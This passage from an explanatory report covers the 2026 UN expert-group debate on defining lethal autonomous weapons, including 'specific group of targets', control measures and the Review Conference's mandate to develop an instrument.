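Governments then needed to exclude weapons whose targets people had chosen from the definition. The final drafts added a sentence that leaves out a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Governments argued over that phrase for part of the group's last week.

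The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate on 1 September, shows what Norway counted as a specific target or a specific group. In Norway's view, an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, because its members are together in one place at one time. Norway counted "enemy combatants" as neither, because the term only names a trait.

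Bangladesh preferred the much stricter wording "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every member of the group. A pilot who drops a sensor fuzed weapon on a column of twelve tanks has determined the group, but perhaps not each tank, and so might pass Norway's test but fail Bangladesh's.

Just before the group finished its work, its chair read an agreed understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion doesn't apply if people give the weapon a category or class and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack. The chair also said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon's designed purpose and primary function don't matter.

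This is the clearest official statement so far that choosing a target description differs from choosing a target. It excludes a Tomahawk sent to a bunker and includes a Harpy looking for any radar of a given type, whether or not either has a communications link. It should also include a drone with a forgotten search mode in its software, since the drone is capable of searching, whereas the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The chair's reading leaves some tension because capability belongs to the weapon, but whether people have determined the target depends on the attack, so the same missile could be excluded in one attack and included in another.

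### How long a chosen target stays chosen

Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers had also determined the moment and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland supported this condition because it saw a loophole without it. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland's delegate argues that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. The scattered tank formation is an example.

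Israel replied that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that determination. Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, because the weather and the enemy's behaviour may change. It suggested that attackers "take into account the anticipated circumstances" instead, and South Korea agreed.

Israel has the better argument about classification. A munition sent after one launcher doesn't start choosing targets just because the launcher has moved beside a clinic. But Ireland is right about the danger, and limits written for autonomous weapons would not apply to a weapon that falls outside the description. The chair's recorded understanding does not specify how old a determination may be.

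### Proposed limits

The December draft would prohibit any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also says that states should take several measures of control:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
- ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
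- ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A weapon with no link could satisfy all of these. It can carry a map, a clock and a counter, and the words "and/or" allow a timer to replace a command from its crew. The drafters evidently did not treat constant contact as essential. In the United Nations transcript on human control, Singapore says that constant control is impossible for air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. The ICRC agrees that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but says it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack.

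The ICRC pointed out that the draft sets no maximum area or flight time, so a box of 2 square kilometres and a province of 10,000 square kilometres could both count as a defined perimeter. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum that negotiators should not present as optional. Bangladesh also complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or think states had to meet all of them.

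Some provisions disappeared from the text during 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC regretted the loss of a rule confining these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That rule would have excluded a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective but may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes. The text also lacked the ban the ICRC wanted on autonomous weapons that target people. By September the chair's suggested wording had also dropped the mention of the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt joined the ICRC in asking for it to be restored.

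On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on acquiring and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" could weaken duties that states already have. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

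Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated that it understood the rule on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, and denied that the text requires constant direct control in every phase. Scharre offers the same reassurance. Türkiye's reading of the rule is fair, but the target description still applies separately, so a weapon can stay within authorised parameters and be autonomous.

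### The decision of 21 November 2026

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where the 128 parties agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Austria argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues.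 The ICRC cited an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that people must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. It also thought such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Türkiye did not want the group's work to become the basis for a treaty. China took a less definite position, supporting the development of rules and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

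Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcoming a significant step forward.

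The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol in 2028 as well. In the meantime, the proposed limits are not binding, and a government that launches a radar-hunting weapon with no communications link and a very large search area need only comply with the existing law of war.
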